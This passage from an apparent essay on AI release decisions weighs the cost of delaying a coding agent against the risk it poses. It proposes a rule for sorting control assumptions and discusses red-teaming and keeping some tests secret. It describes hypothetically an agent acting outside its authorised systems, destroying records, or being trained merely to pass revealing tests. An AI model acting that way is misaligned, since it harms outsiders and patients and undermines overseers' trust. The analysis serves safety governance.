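Delaying a release has drawbacks, some of which affect safety. In August, Pachocki spoke of an urgent need to prepare for similar models from other developers. OpenAI has also argued that releasing AI widely lets more people help society adapt to it. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company compared this to making driving safer through better roads and seat belts, without stopping people from driving. The comparison is a good argument for releasing a model whose risks other people can reduce, but a poor one for releasing a model with a known fault that only the developer can repair, like Baronchelli's faulty brakes.

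IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, and that it acknowledges its safety cases slow releases. Competition makes such delays harder to accept. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI can lower its required safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions discourage developers from repeatedly weakening safeguards to match each other, but a single careless competitor could still lead more careful developers to weaken theirs.

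A delay can also cost users more than it saves them. Suppose the company needs two months to build the coding agent's restricted mode, and a day of engineering is worth $500. Delaying the release for all 200 customers would cost them about 1,800 days of saved work, worth $900,000. At six harmful sessions a year, the delay would be expected to prevent one, and a destroyed database costs $200,000.

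This comparison treats every loss as money. Suppose 20 of the customers are clinics, where a lost record could injure a patient. The company could release the agent on time but wait to connect it to the clinics' live systems until the restricted mode is ready. If each clinic lost a third of the time it would have saved, the cost would be about $30,000, or a thirtieth of the cost of delaying the whole release.

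Some assumptions can only be tested in use, such as whether engineers will still read approval requests in the ninth month. Reviewers who insisted on proof before release would therefore block the agent forever. Releasing it first to a few customers who can recover from a mistake would provide evidence at less risk than ignoring the question and releasing it to all 200 customers at once.

### A rule for sorting assumptions

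A developer can use these considerations before release to sort the assumptions that its control of the system depends on and that could prove false. It first decides what counts as serious harm, then asks whether each assumption, if it failed, could lead to such harm before anyone could stop it. If not, the developer can accept the assumption and monitor whether it still holds. If so, the developer asks whether a restriction would prevent the harm even after the assumption had failed. If one would, it can release the system with that restriction. Otherwise it delays the release until it has tested the assumption or provided for its failure.

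For the coding agent, the company might decide as follows, counting injury to a patient or damage to outsiders as serious harm:

| Assumption | If it fails | Decision | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers produce flags at the pilot's rate | The backlog grows gradually, and reserve reviewers need only a week's training | Accept and watch | The company trains the reserves after three days with more than 55 flags a day |
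| Clinics keep human approval on | A faulty command could destroy patients' records | Limit | Clinics get live access once the restricted mode has passed a drill |
| The agent touches only systems its customer has authorised | It could damage an outsider's system that nobody at the company is monitoring | Block | The company builds a barrier that doesn't depend on the agent's obedience, and a red team attacks it |

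The last assumption blocks the release because restricting the agent to a few customers wouldn't help if it didn't stay within their systems. The same reasoning supports OpenAI's different decisions about its two models. OpenAI could reduce the danger from GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability by controlling who used it and for what. A model that doesn't reliably stay within its authorised limits is harder to release safely under restrictions, unless something other than the model enforces those limits.

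The rule should also keep endless doubts from delaying a release indefinitely. A reviewer who wants to block the release should have to identify the assumption, a plausible reason it could fail, the harm that could follow, and the evidence that would settle the question. "The agent might do something nobody has thought of" is true of every release, and no test can settle it. That doubt justifies starting with few customers and keeping a way to withdraw the agent, but not waiting indefinitely.

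The chief executive may still need the power to overrule a reviewer, because reviewers can be wrong. But the company could require her to send the board her written reasons and the reviewer's objection before the release. Each assumption the company accepts or limits also needs a named owner and a date for the next check. These might have kept the Bhopal auditors' findings from going unanswered for two years.

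Finally, the company should decide in advance what evidence would lift a block on release. Barez warns that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not fix its cause. If the agent left its authorised systems in five of the red team's tests, the engineers could train it to pass those five, but it might still leave them in other situations. The company should therefore keep some tests secret from the engineers who make the repair, and have the red team write new ones afterwards.
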